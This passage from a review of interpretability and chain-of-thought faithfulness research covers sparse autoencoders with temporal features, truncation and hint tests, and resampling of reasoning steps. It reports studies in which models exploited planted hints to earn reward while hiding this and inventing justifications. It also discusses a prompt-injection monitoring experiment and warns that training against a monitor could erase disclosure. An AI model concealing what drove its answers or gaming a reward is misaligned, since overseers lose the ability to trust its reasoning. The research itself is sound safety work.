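- **Garden-path sentences.** In "The old man the boat", "man" turns out to be a verb. Grouping words by their predictable parts gave the correct reading, whereas standard SAE codes gave the misleading one. Across 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, the similarities between phrases barely changed for the predictable part but changed a great deal for SAEs.
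- **Dialogue.** On a two-dimensional map of 1,000 chats, only the predictable part cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's. A single chat followed a smooth path, with a score of about 2 on a measure of how much a path twists, compared with 25 to 30 for standard SAEs.

The garden-path comparison is hard to interpret. Lubana and colleagues take the stable similarities as a sign that the code represents both readings until the object resolves the ambiguity, but a code that did not represent the ambiguity could produce the same stability.

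A fourth test checked whether changing the codes changed the model's predictions. The model read a random walk on a three-by-three grid of words, in which each word could follow only its neighbours, and learned to predict valid next words. The researchers then replaced the code at the last token with the code for another position on the grid. Replacing the predictable part shifted the model's predictions to the new position's neighbours for four of the nine positions. The same edit with standard SAE codes had essentially no effect.

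The grid test shows that the predictable part can carry information the model uses about where it is in a sequence. But the researchers supplied the sequence, a random walk, so the model had no approach to choose or abandon. None of the tests used a reasoning trace.

### Rewarding features for staying the same

A more direct way to get slow features is to train for them. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) reserves 20% of the dictionary for "high-level" features, which are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves. The full dictionary is also trained to reconstruct it, which leaves the finer detail to the other 80%.

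An extra term in the objective makes the high-level features stable. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, shuffled so that the pairs come from many texts. If $u_i$ holds the high-level strengths at one token of pair $i$, and $v_i$ holds those at the token before it, the term is

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(u_i,v_j)}}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity. A matching term makes the comparison in the other direction. With two pairs, features that match perfectly within each pair and not at all between pairs give a loss of 0.31. Features that never changed would match everywhere and give 0.69, so the SAE can't satisfy the objective by making its features constant.

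Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pile text with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. One baseline was a Matryoshka SAE, which splits its dictionary in the same way but has no reward for stability. They measured smoothness by the largest jump in a feature's strength between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so a lower score means a smoother feature. In Gemma, the high-level features scored 0.10, against 0.15 for the same group in the Matryoshka SAE. Across the whole dictionary, the scores were 0.13 and 0.14, which suggests that the method mainly sorted fast and slow content into separate groups. Both SAEs explained 75% of the variance.

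The slow features carried information about content. Probes on the Temporal SAE were better than probes on the baselines at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. When the researchers joined four unrelated passages, the active features changed at each join, although some stayed active in later passages where they no longer fitted the text.

Which information counts as high-level depends on the distance between the paired tokens. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with one from further back instead of its neighbour, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points, while accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. Accuracy on the subject hardly changed.

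The separation may also be fragile. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found the same split in Gemma but not in Pythia. In Pythia, the group meant to be slow scored 0.18 and the fast group 0.11, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 and 0.17.

Bhalla and colleagues tested for causal effects by steering Gemma with 30 features. The high-level features introduced the intended content with less damage to the text than features from other SAEs, which often made the model repeat a word. This shows that the features can change what a model writes about, but not that they control how it solves a problem.

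The exam questions in these tests were text the model read, not reasoning it had written. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does apply Temporal SAEs to reasoning, using them to follow features during reinforcement learning on the grounds that reasoning unfolds over many tokens. That is a reason to expect stable features to help, but it doesn't show that a stable feature represents a step of reasoning.

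### Learning how long each feature lasts

Temporal SAEs fix in advance how many features should be slow. Luo and colleagues let training decide. In their Persistent SAE, each feature $j$ has a state $h_j$ that carries over from one token to the next:

$$h_j^{(t)}=r_j\,h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-r_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's ordinary strength at token $t$, and $r_j$ is a learned persistence coefficient between 0 and 0.999. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states, so a feature gets a high coefficient only if carrying it forward improves the reconstruction.

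If a feature with a coefficient of 0.9 has a strength of 10 at one token and zero afterwards, its state is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. The table shows how much of a state is left if the feature stays inactive.

| Persistence coefficient | After 1 token | After 10 tokens | After 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (median in Pythia-160M) | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.44 (95th percentile in Pythia-160M) | 44% | 0.03% | 0% |
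| 0.92 (a slow feature for cosmology in Gemma-2-2B) | 92% | 43% | 1% |
| 0.999 (maximum allowed) | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Most features therefore have almost no memory, and even the cosmology feature loses half its state in about eight tokens. Features decayed more slowly in larger models, with the median coefficient rising from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. But a coefficient of 0.338 leaves only about a tenth of the state after two tokens.

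Luo and colleagues trained on the same kind of text as Bhalla and colleagues, with 16,384 features and sequences of 256 tokens. In Gemma, the Persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance, as much as the best standard SAE, but its state had several hundred active features per token instead of about 20. When limited to its 20 strongest features, it explained 69%, compared with 72% for the best standard SAE.

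The slowest features tracked the subject of a text well. The researchers joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject. In Gemma, a probe on the slowest 0.5% of features had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.54 for a random 0.5% and 0.83 for the whole dictionary.

A much simpler method did better when it could use every feature. Luo and colleagues averaged all of an ordinary SAE's feature strengths over time with a fixed coefficient of 0.9 and got an AUC of 0.91. But the averaged features explained at most 33% of the variance, and a random 1% of them gave an AUC of only 0.64. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates information about the subject in a few identifiable features while still reconstructing the activations well.

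They also compared their method with Temporal Feature Analysis, which adds about a billion parameters to a dictionary of this size, whereas a Persistent SAE adds about 16,000. In their Gemma test, Temporal Feature Analysis explained only 62% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues had found that it matched standard SAEs, but they had trained it on twice as many tokens.

Of these studies, Luo and colleagues' test on AI agents comes closest to examining a reasoning trace. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent reads, such as an email. The agent may act on it hundreds of tokens later. Luo and colleagues used records of a Llama 3.3 70B agent that had read such instructions without carrying them out, and records with no attack. They had Gemma-2-2B read each record as a monitor, and trained probes at the end of the suspect passage to detect an injection.

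Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the clearest signal at that point, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens. Slow features kept more of the signal up to 350 tokens later. With a coefficient of 0.92, almost none of the original state would remain after 350 tokens, so the slow features must have become active again along the way, unless some had much higher coefficients. Luo and colleagues suspect that both memory and reactivation contribute.

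They then asked the monitor whether it should flag the record and pushed its activation along a direction built from slow features. This raised the chance of a "yes" more than pushing along directions from other SAEs did. They applied the push at the token where the monitor answered, so the experiment doesn't test whether the features had carried the information to that token. The push also affected only Gemma's judgement of the record, and the researchers say it establishes nothing about what caused the agent's actions.

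### Averaging over a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, drop the individual tokens altogether. They average the activations over one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and train an SAE to reconstruct the average:

$$\bar x=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}x_t,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert\bar x-\hat{\bar x}\rVert^2$$

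$T$ is the set of tokens in the turn. Details that vary from word to word tend to cancel in the average, while the topic and style remain. An SAE limited to 128 active features then produces a list of about the same length for a turn of 10 words as for one of 10,000.

Der and colleagues trained their model on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for about 1.6 million assistant turns from real chats with language models. Its relative error on new turns was 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an ordinary SAE given the averages.

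They then had Claude summarize each of 2,000 turns under 24 headings, such as tone and intended audience. A Claude model judged which SAE's feature labels covered the summary more completely. Turn-averaged features won 80% of comparisons with an ordinary SAE's features ranked by their peak strength. But when the judge had to use the labels to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. The advantage in coverage also disappeared when the researchers supplied the start of the judge's reply, a common way to control its format.

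In one example that looks relevant to reasoning, an assistant had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active features labelled as wrong answers to digit puzzles and as confident numerical errors, while the ordinary SAE had no active features about errors. However, the first feature may respond to a type of puzzle that the model usually gets wrong. Testing it on correct answers to the same puzzles would show whether it detects the mistake. The labels can also be inaccurate. For example, a "deep learning" feature was active for a research paper on drawing individual blades of grass in 3D scenes.

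Averaging makes attribution graphs much smaller. At 128 features per layer, a graph over four layers has at most 512 feature nodes per turn, however long the turn is. Der and colleagues built one for a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied, and then produced repetitive nonsense. Using a pruned version of the graph, they traced the nonsense by hand to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to earlier features for nuclear weapons. Suppressing the override feature and letting the model reply again would test this explanation.

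They tested the edges in graphs for 300 conversations by changing the features at the start of the 40 strongest edges between layers and measuring how the features at the other end responded. The response was almost always in the predicted direction, which is evidence that some features affect others. Its size matched the prediction less closely for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones, and the match weakened as conversations grew longer.

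A reasoning trace would normally be part of a single turn, and averaging over the turn discards the order of everything in it. The method could treat each sentence as its own span, but Der and colleagues tested it on turns and whole documents. With 250 sentences, a four-layer graph could have up to 128,000 nodes, which would bring back much of the size problem.

### A topic can outlast a decision

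All these methods find content that changes slowly, and in most of the tests that content was a subject, a style or a speaker. A decision can change abruptly while the subject stays the same. If a model starts the cookie problem by dividing and then switches to multiplying, a feature for arithmetic word problems would stay active at a steady strength and would not reveal the switch.

The training objectives can even make a switch harder to detect. The stability term in a Temporal SAE penalises high-level features that change between neighbouring tokens, so a sudden change of approach is more likely to end up among the low-level features, with punctuation and word endings. In a Persistent SAE, a feature with a coefficient of 0.92 takes about eight tokens to reach half strength, which makes it harder to tell when the feature started. Temporal Feature Analysis should place the switch in the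 new part of the activation, but every unexpected number or word goes there too.

A plan doesn't have to be represented over many tokens either. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, steering changed the planned word only at the line break before the second line. A method that favours features active over long stretches could miss such a plan. A feature that recurs throughout a solution also doesn't have to represent a plan. Ma and colleagues describe one that responds to words such as "then", "next" and "initially", whether the text is a calculation or an account of painting a room.

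*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* uses a method designed for reasoning traces. Each step's encoding is meant to capture only what that step adds, since the features of earlier steps already represent the background. A change of approach, a new intermediate result, or a new wording of an old one would all count as additions.

Representing how one step leads to another is harder still. In a Persistent SAE, each feature carries forward only its own strength, so it can't represent one feature, such as "doubt", leading to another, such as "multiplication". Luo and colleagues added such links to an ordinary SAE by letting each feature contribute to the later reconstruction of features that tend to be active near it. This helped only slightly more than linking each feature to random features whose directions overlapped with its own to the same degree.

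They caution that reconstruction may be a weak signal for judging such links. The same concern applies to all these methods, because each learns its features mainly by reconstructing activations. The choice between dividing and multiplying might change only a small part of an activation. An SAE could then fail to represent that choice with little increase in reconstruction error, even if the choice determined every line that followed.

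## Does the answer depend on the reasoning the model writes?

A reasoning trace is the most obvious explanation of how a model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent chain-of-thought papers (244 of 1,000) also treat chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable. Researchers check whether a trace explains the answer in two main ways. They edit the trace to see whether the answer changes, or they plant a hint in the question to see whether the trace mentions the hint's influence.

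### Cutting the trace short

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several of the edits still in use. Its main model had 175 billion parameters and wrote traces of about four sentences on eight multiple-choice tasks. The early-answering test cut each trace after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If this answer differs from the final one, the model needed something after the cut. If the two match, it could reach that answer without the rest.

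Lanham and colleagues plot how often the forced answer matches the final one as the model is given more of its reasoning, and score each task by the area above that curve. Suppose the answers to the cookie problem match 20% of the time with no reasoning, 30% after one line, 90% after two and 100% after all three. The area between the curve and 100% is then 0.40. A score of zero would mean that the answer never changed. The table also gives the score for a test in which they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model write the rest.

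| Task | Early answering | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so a model's answers can depend on its written reasoning without becoming more accurate. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy on any task, which suggests that extra computing time alone does not explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so its wording probably did not encode useful information beyond its meaning.

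On seven of the eight tasks, writing out reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without writing out its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* notes that this pattern came from a single family of proprietary models.

Recent work finds the same early stability in longer traces. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), forced answers often settled early, and models wrote a large share of their tokens after the answer last changed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a point after which the answer's probability barely moves, although the model continues to hedge and recheck. Stopping at that point cut up to 55% of the trace with little loss of accuracy. However, this early stability depends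 on the difficulty of the task. Using forced answers, Boppana and colleagues found the same contrast between MMLU and the harder GPQA-Diamond as they had found with probes.

Even when the forced answer is stable, the text after the cut can serve a purpose. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have changed the answer if there had been a mistake. A stable answer can also depend on the text before the cut. If a researcher cuts the cookie solution after "96", the model may do the last division in one forward pass and answer 6, but that answer still depends on the written 96.

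### Deleting one sentence

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from traces by 16 models, then gave each model the question and the remaining sentences and asked for the answer again. They define necessity as the share of deletions that change the answer, and sufficiency as the share of sentences that recover the original answer when the model is given only that sentence and the question. The test needs no access to a model's weights and costs one or two dollars per model and task.

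| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, school maths | Sufficiency, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

If deleting a sentence changes the answer, the sentence apparently supplied something that the model did not get from the question or the rest of the text. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, and they attribute a model's use of its steps to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

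The figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. A film review is either positive or negative, and the model still had the review, so even guessing would have matched the original answer about half the time. A match rate of 1.6% looks more like a failure to obtain or read the model's answers. Fixing one such failure, a fault in the program that extracted answers, lowered Claude Opus's necessity on a news-classification task from 73% to 3.5%. The claim about training is also partly circular, because Basu and Chakraborty classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking reinforcement learning based on its behaviour.

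The low figures are more credible, but they don't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. The model could have solved the problem again from the question or found the missing information elsewhere in the reasoning. On school mathematics, written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 percentage points, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. The sentences evidently helped as a group, though the model usually didn't need any particular one.

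Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with a bound, but they reverse the inequality. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, necessity can be at most $1/k$, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. The bound implies at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough for a necessity of zero, since deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact.

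### Inserting an error

If a model changes its answer after a researcher inserts an error into its written reasoning, it probably used the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the error or corrected it.

Ye, Loffgren and colleagues measure a drop in confidence instead of counting changed answers. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they corrupt one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and cut everything after it. They then take the margin between the logit of the correct answer and that of its closest rival. With $m$ for this margin, their score, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), is

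$$\text{NLDD}=\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}\times100$$

A margin that falls from 4 to 1 gives a score of 75, and one that rises from 4 to 5 gives −25. A score near zero means that the edit made little difference. (Ye and colleagues also divide both margins by a constant for each model, to make models comparable, but the constant cancels.)

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) |
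|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

All three models solved at least 99% of these problems with the original traces. On the logic puzzles, Gemma became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning was wrong and incomplete, so its accuracy there is weak evidence of whether it relied on the trace.

Ye and colleagues also report that corruption does the most damage on average at a step 70–85% of the way through a trace, which they call the "reasoning horizon". The horizon varies more widely across individual tasks, from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16, which leaves no steps after it.

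The cut makes the scores harder to interpret. A high score may reflect the loss of later steps rather than the error, especially in arithmetic, where the last step usually contains the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean the steps before the error were already enough to produce the answer.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how much a stated answer can distort such tests. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Models with about 7 billion parameters got almost every question wrong when correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line. Larger models were less affected, and a 32-billion-parameter model followed the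 wrong line about 1% of the time.

Garcia's main tests used solutions from benchmarks, not traces the models wrote. Even so, a test that corrupts the answer line partly measures whether the model copies that line. Garcia also recommends checking how well the model does with the question alone, since a model that doesn't need the trace will seem unaffected by any edit to it.

### Why a used step can look unused

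Suppose a model calculates 8 × 12 = 96 in the cookie problem and then checks it with 24 × 4 = 96. If a researcher corrupts one line, the model can still get 96 from the other, so a test that edits one line at a time may suggest that neither matters.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, allow for this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small errors in their numbers. Each time, they force an answer right after the step and measure how much altering the step changes the probability of the model's original answer. If these changes are $\Delta_{\text{intact}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{altered}}$, the True-Thinking Score is

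$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac12\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}|+|\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

In a hypothetical example, altering the check lowers the probability of 6 from 0.98 to 0.97 when the first calculation is right, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when it is wrong. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.255, whereas a test on the intact trace would show a drop of only 0.01.

Many steps still score close to zero. On competition mathematics, about 35% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy in a third model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, so redundancy with earlier steps does not explain every low score. But the edits change numbers, so they test calculations better than they test sentences that choose an approach.

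Self-correction can also hide a step's influence. If a researcher changes the 96 to 86 and lets the model continue, the model may write "wait, 8 × 12 is 96" and still answer 6. Someone who compares only the final answers would count the altered line as unused, even though the model responded to it.

Edits can also mislead in the other direction. A capable model would almost never write "8 × 12 = 86", so its response to that line may not show how it treats its own text. Ye and colleagues discard edits that the model finds too improbable. Forced answering has a similar weakness, because the model rarely stops mid-trace on its own. Perhaps for this reason, Boppana and colleagues found that in smaller models a probe became more accurate over the trace while forced answers did not. Resampling avoids much of the problem by replacing a step with another that the model might have written.

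### Planting a hint

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025), Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned it. Claude's did 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For more worrying hints, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

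In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers matching a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often invented a justification for the wrong answer instead.

If a hint changes the answer and the model doesn't mention it, the trace omits a cause of the answer. A mention is weaker evidence that the trace is faithful, since a model can refer to a hint when checking its answer without having relied on it. If the hint doesn't change the answer, the test gives no evidence about whether the model discloses hints that influence it.

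Measured acknowledgement rates also depend on whether researchers check the reasoning or the final answer, and on what they count as an acknowledgement. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer to the user, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. *Lie to Me* (2026) found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning traces by searching for keywords, which is a looser standard than requiring the model to admit that the hint mattered.

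Anthropic suggested that models might find it harder to omit their real reasoning on tasks that require them to write it out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this on eleven newer models, using graduate-level questions that each model could usually answer. Some hints stated an answer, while others gave a calculation that led to one. When the hint stated an answer, every model's rate of following it without disclosing it was higher than chance would predict, by between 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required calculation, the excess fell to near zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of those hints but nearly always disclosed them.

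The experiment doesn't show why models stopped following the harder hints. They may have been unable to decode them, or reasoning explicitly may have made them less likely to use them. Models also tended to disclose hints they could have decoded without writing anything down. Dhoot and colleagues therefore warn that this disclosure may be a habit, and that training against a monitor could remove it.

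### Is an omitted hint a sign of unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Many influences combine to produce a model's answer, and any account in words has to leave some out, so a trace can omit the hint and still describe reasoning the model used. They also think hint tests are closer to tests of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the researcher decides in advance which influence the explanation must include.

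At least 80% of the relevant traces from three small models omitted the hint, which is the usual result. In one of the other tests on those same traces, replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for larger models, so those answers depended on the text even though it never mentioned the hint.

Their most direct evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the trace. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the traces the model writes for each. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

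$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises it to 0.4. Leaving out the hint but supplying the trace the model wrote with the hint raises it to 0.5. The hint's direct effect is then 0.3, and its indirect effect, through the trace, is 0.4. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a reliable indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, using only traces that did not mention the hint. In some cases it was larger than the direct effect.

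So these traces do influence the answer, but they can still mislead a reader about where it came from. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku derived a cosine of 0.8 from a user's hint and used it to reach its answer, but the text didn't show where the number came from. Someone auditing a model for improper influences needs to know that the model used the hint, even if every written step contributed to the answer.

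Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and measured the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, this chance rose to nearly 90% for the professor hint in Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% in the other two small models. They take the rise as a sign that the model had left the hint out for lack of space. But if each sample had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would produce at least one mention 89% of the time. A mention in one trace doesn't make the other 15 more complete. For metadata and visual hints, extra samples barely helped the small models, possibly because the chance per sample was close to zero.

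The language model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint was also unreliable, finding only 31% of the real mentions. The findings from the alternative tests held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only traces with none of the hint's words.

### Reading the text and reading the activations

Unlike most internal methods, a reasoning trace supplies complete propositions, such as what a doubt is about. Traces are also available for models whose weights are private, and they record long stretches of work in order. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* recommends treating a trace more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a narrative of the model's reasoning. On that view, a trace can be useful evidence even if it omits some influences on the answer.

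Internal methods can reveal some of what the text omits. Zaman and Srivastava applied the logit lens to traces that contained no words from the professor hint. At some layers, words such as "Stanford" or "professor" were among the five most likely tokens, often where the model wrote "however" or began a numbered step. The lens alone does not show that the hint affected the answer at those points.

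Comparing the two kinds of evidence can also help distinguish real reconsideration from repetition. Boppana and colleagues' probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU. In those traces, R1 reconsidered, backtracked or reported a realisation less than half as often per step as in the others.

In one trace, about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in an answer before R1 began to reason. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. In another, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe predicted the answer for Python 2 until R1 wrote that the question concerned Python 3. Both the text and the probe's prediction then switched to another answer. Both traces read like deliberation, and only the probe showed that the reasoning in the first had little effect on the predicted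 answer. The probe also detected the change in the second trace, but the reason for it appeared only in the text.

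## Which steps would have changed the outcome?

Resampling treats a reasoning trace as one of many that the model could have written. A researcher samples new continuations (rollouts) from different points in the trace and compares their final answers. This can detect the influence of text that the rest of the trace never mentions, which attribution does badly. In the cookie problem, the model remarks that one and a half cookies looks wrong. If half of the rollouts that start just before this remark end in 6, and nearly all of those that start just after it do, then the remark made 6 a more likely answer.

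### Forks at single tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this to every token of an answer. They had GPT-3.5 write one answer by always choosing the likeliest token. At each position they took up to ten possible tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$ at position $t$, the distribution for the position is a weighted average:

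$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

In one of their examples, a model is asked who the British head of state is and first writes down the current year. With invented numbers, the model might write "2021" with probability 0.3 and then answer "Queen Elizabeth" 90% of the time, or write "2024" with probability 0.7 and then give that answer 10% of the time. Before the model writes the year, the chance of "Queen Elizabeth" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Afterwards, it is 0.9 if the year was "2021" and 0.1 if it was "2024".

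In one real case, a model was asked about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Someone who looked only at the end of the answer would have found the model almost certain, although its confidence at the start was about 40%.

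Other forks occurred at tokens that look trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the model's most likely answer depended on whether it wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes in $o_t$ on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one in 63% of answers to a letter puzzle, 43% on MMLU, 27% on school mathematics and none on a simple coin-flip task. They also estimated the chance that the model finishes an answer without sampling a token that would have greatly changed the outcome. For a question with two possible answers, their threshold for a great change was a shift of about 42 percentage points. The chance of finishing without one averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Even a 2% risk at each of 100 tokens leaves only a 13% chance of avoiding such a token throughout.

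*Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with many more samples, the distribution of outcomes is smooth across almost all positions and changes suddenly only at a few key points. Many of the small movements in a curve estimated from few samples are therefore probably noise.

### Resampling whole sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, whose traces are much longer than GPT-3.5's answers, and resampled sentences instead of tokens. They used a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and chose ten competition mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

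In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each hexadecimal (base-16) digit corresponds to four bits, which makes 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In the correct trace, the model first settles on 20, then in sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from that.

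To measure the importance of a sentence $S_i$, Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 rollouts from just before it, in which the model wrote some other sentence $T_i$ in its place, and 100 from just after it. They compared the two distributions of final answers using KL divergence, which for distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The replacement sentence often means much the same as the original, which makes the original's measured effect smaller. Suppose the model reaches 19 in 90% of rollouts after sentence 13. Without that sentence, half of the rollouts open with a similar proposal and reach 19 just as often, while the other half open differently and reach it only 30% of the time, so 60% reach it overall. Comparing all the rollouts without sentence 13 to those with it gives a divergence of 0.31, but comparing only those that open differently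 gives 1.03.

Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the replacements with a different meaning:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A'$ is the final answer in rollouts that start before the sentence, and $A$ is the final answer in rollouts that keep it. A small model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences.

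The paper lists five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Converting to decimal first led to the right answer, as did converting "step by step". Thinking about the conversion process led to a wrong answer, and so did converting the first few digits to binary. In the fifth replacement, the model wrote the first 6 as 0110, which makes the misleading zero visible, but this rollout also ended with a wrong answer.

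The filter is crude, and the small model may well treat "So it's 19 bits" and "So it's 20 bits" as equivalent because they share nearly all their words. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter. This problem affects calculations most, because the model being studied seldom writes anything different at a line such as "6 × 256 = 1536".

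Sampling error is another limit. If the true chance of a right answer is 50%, the accuracy measured over 100 rollouts has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 7. Even if no sentence in a 144-sentence trace had any effect, about seven sentences would appear to shift accuracy by 14 points or more.

### The turn at sentence 13

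In the hexadecimal trace, the chance of answering 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model counted the digits, multiplied five by four and concluded that the answer was 20. The chance rose sharply at sentence 13, and no other sentence in the trace had higher counterfactual importance.

Forced answering misses this turn because sentence 13 matters for the work it leads to, and a forced answer shows only what the model can conclude from the work already done. If a researcher makes the model answer right after sentence 13, the model has not yet converted anything, and the only result it has written is 20.

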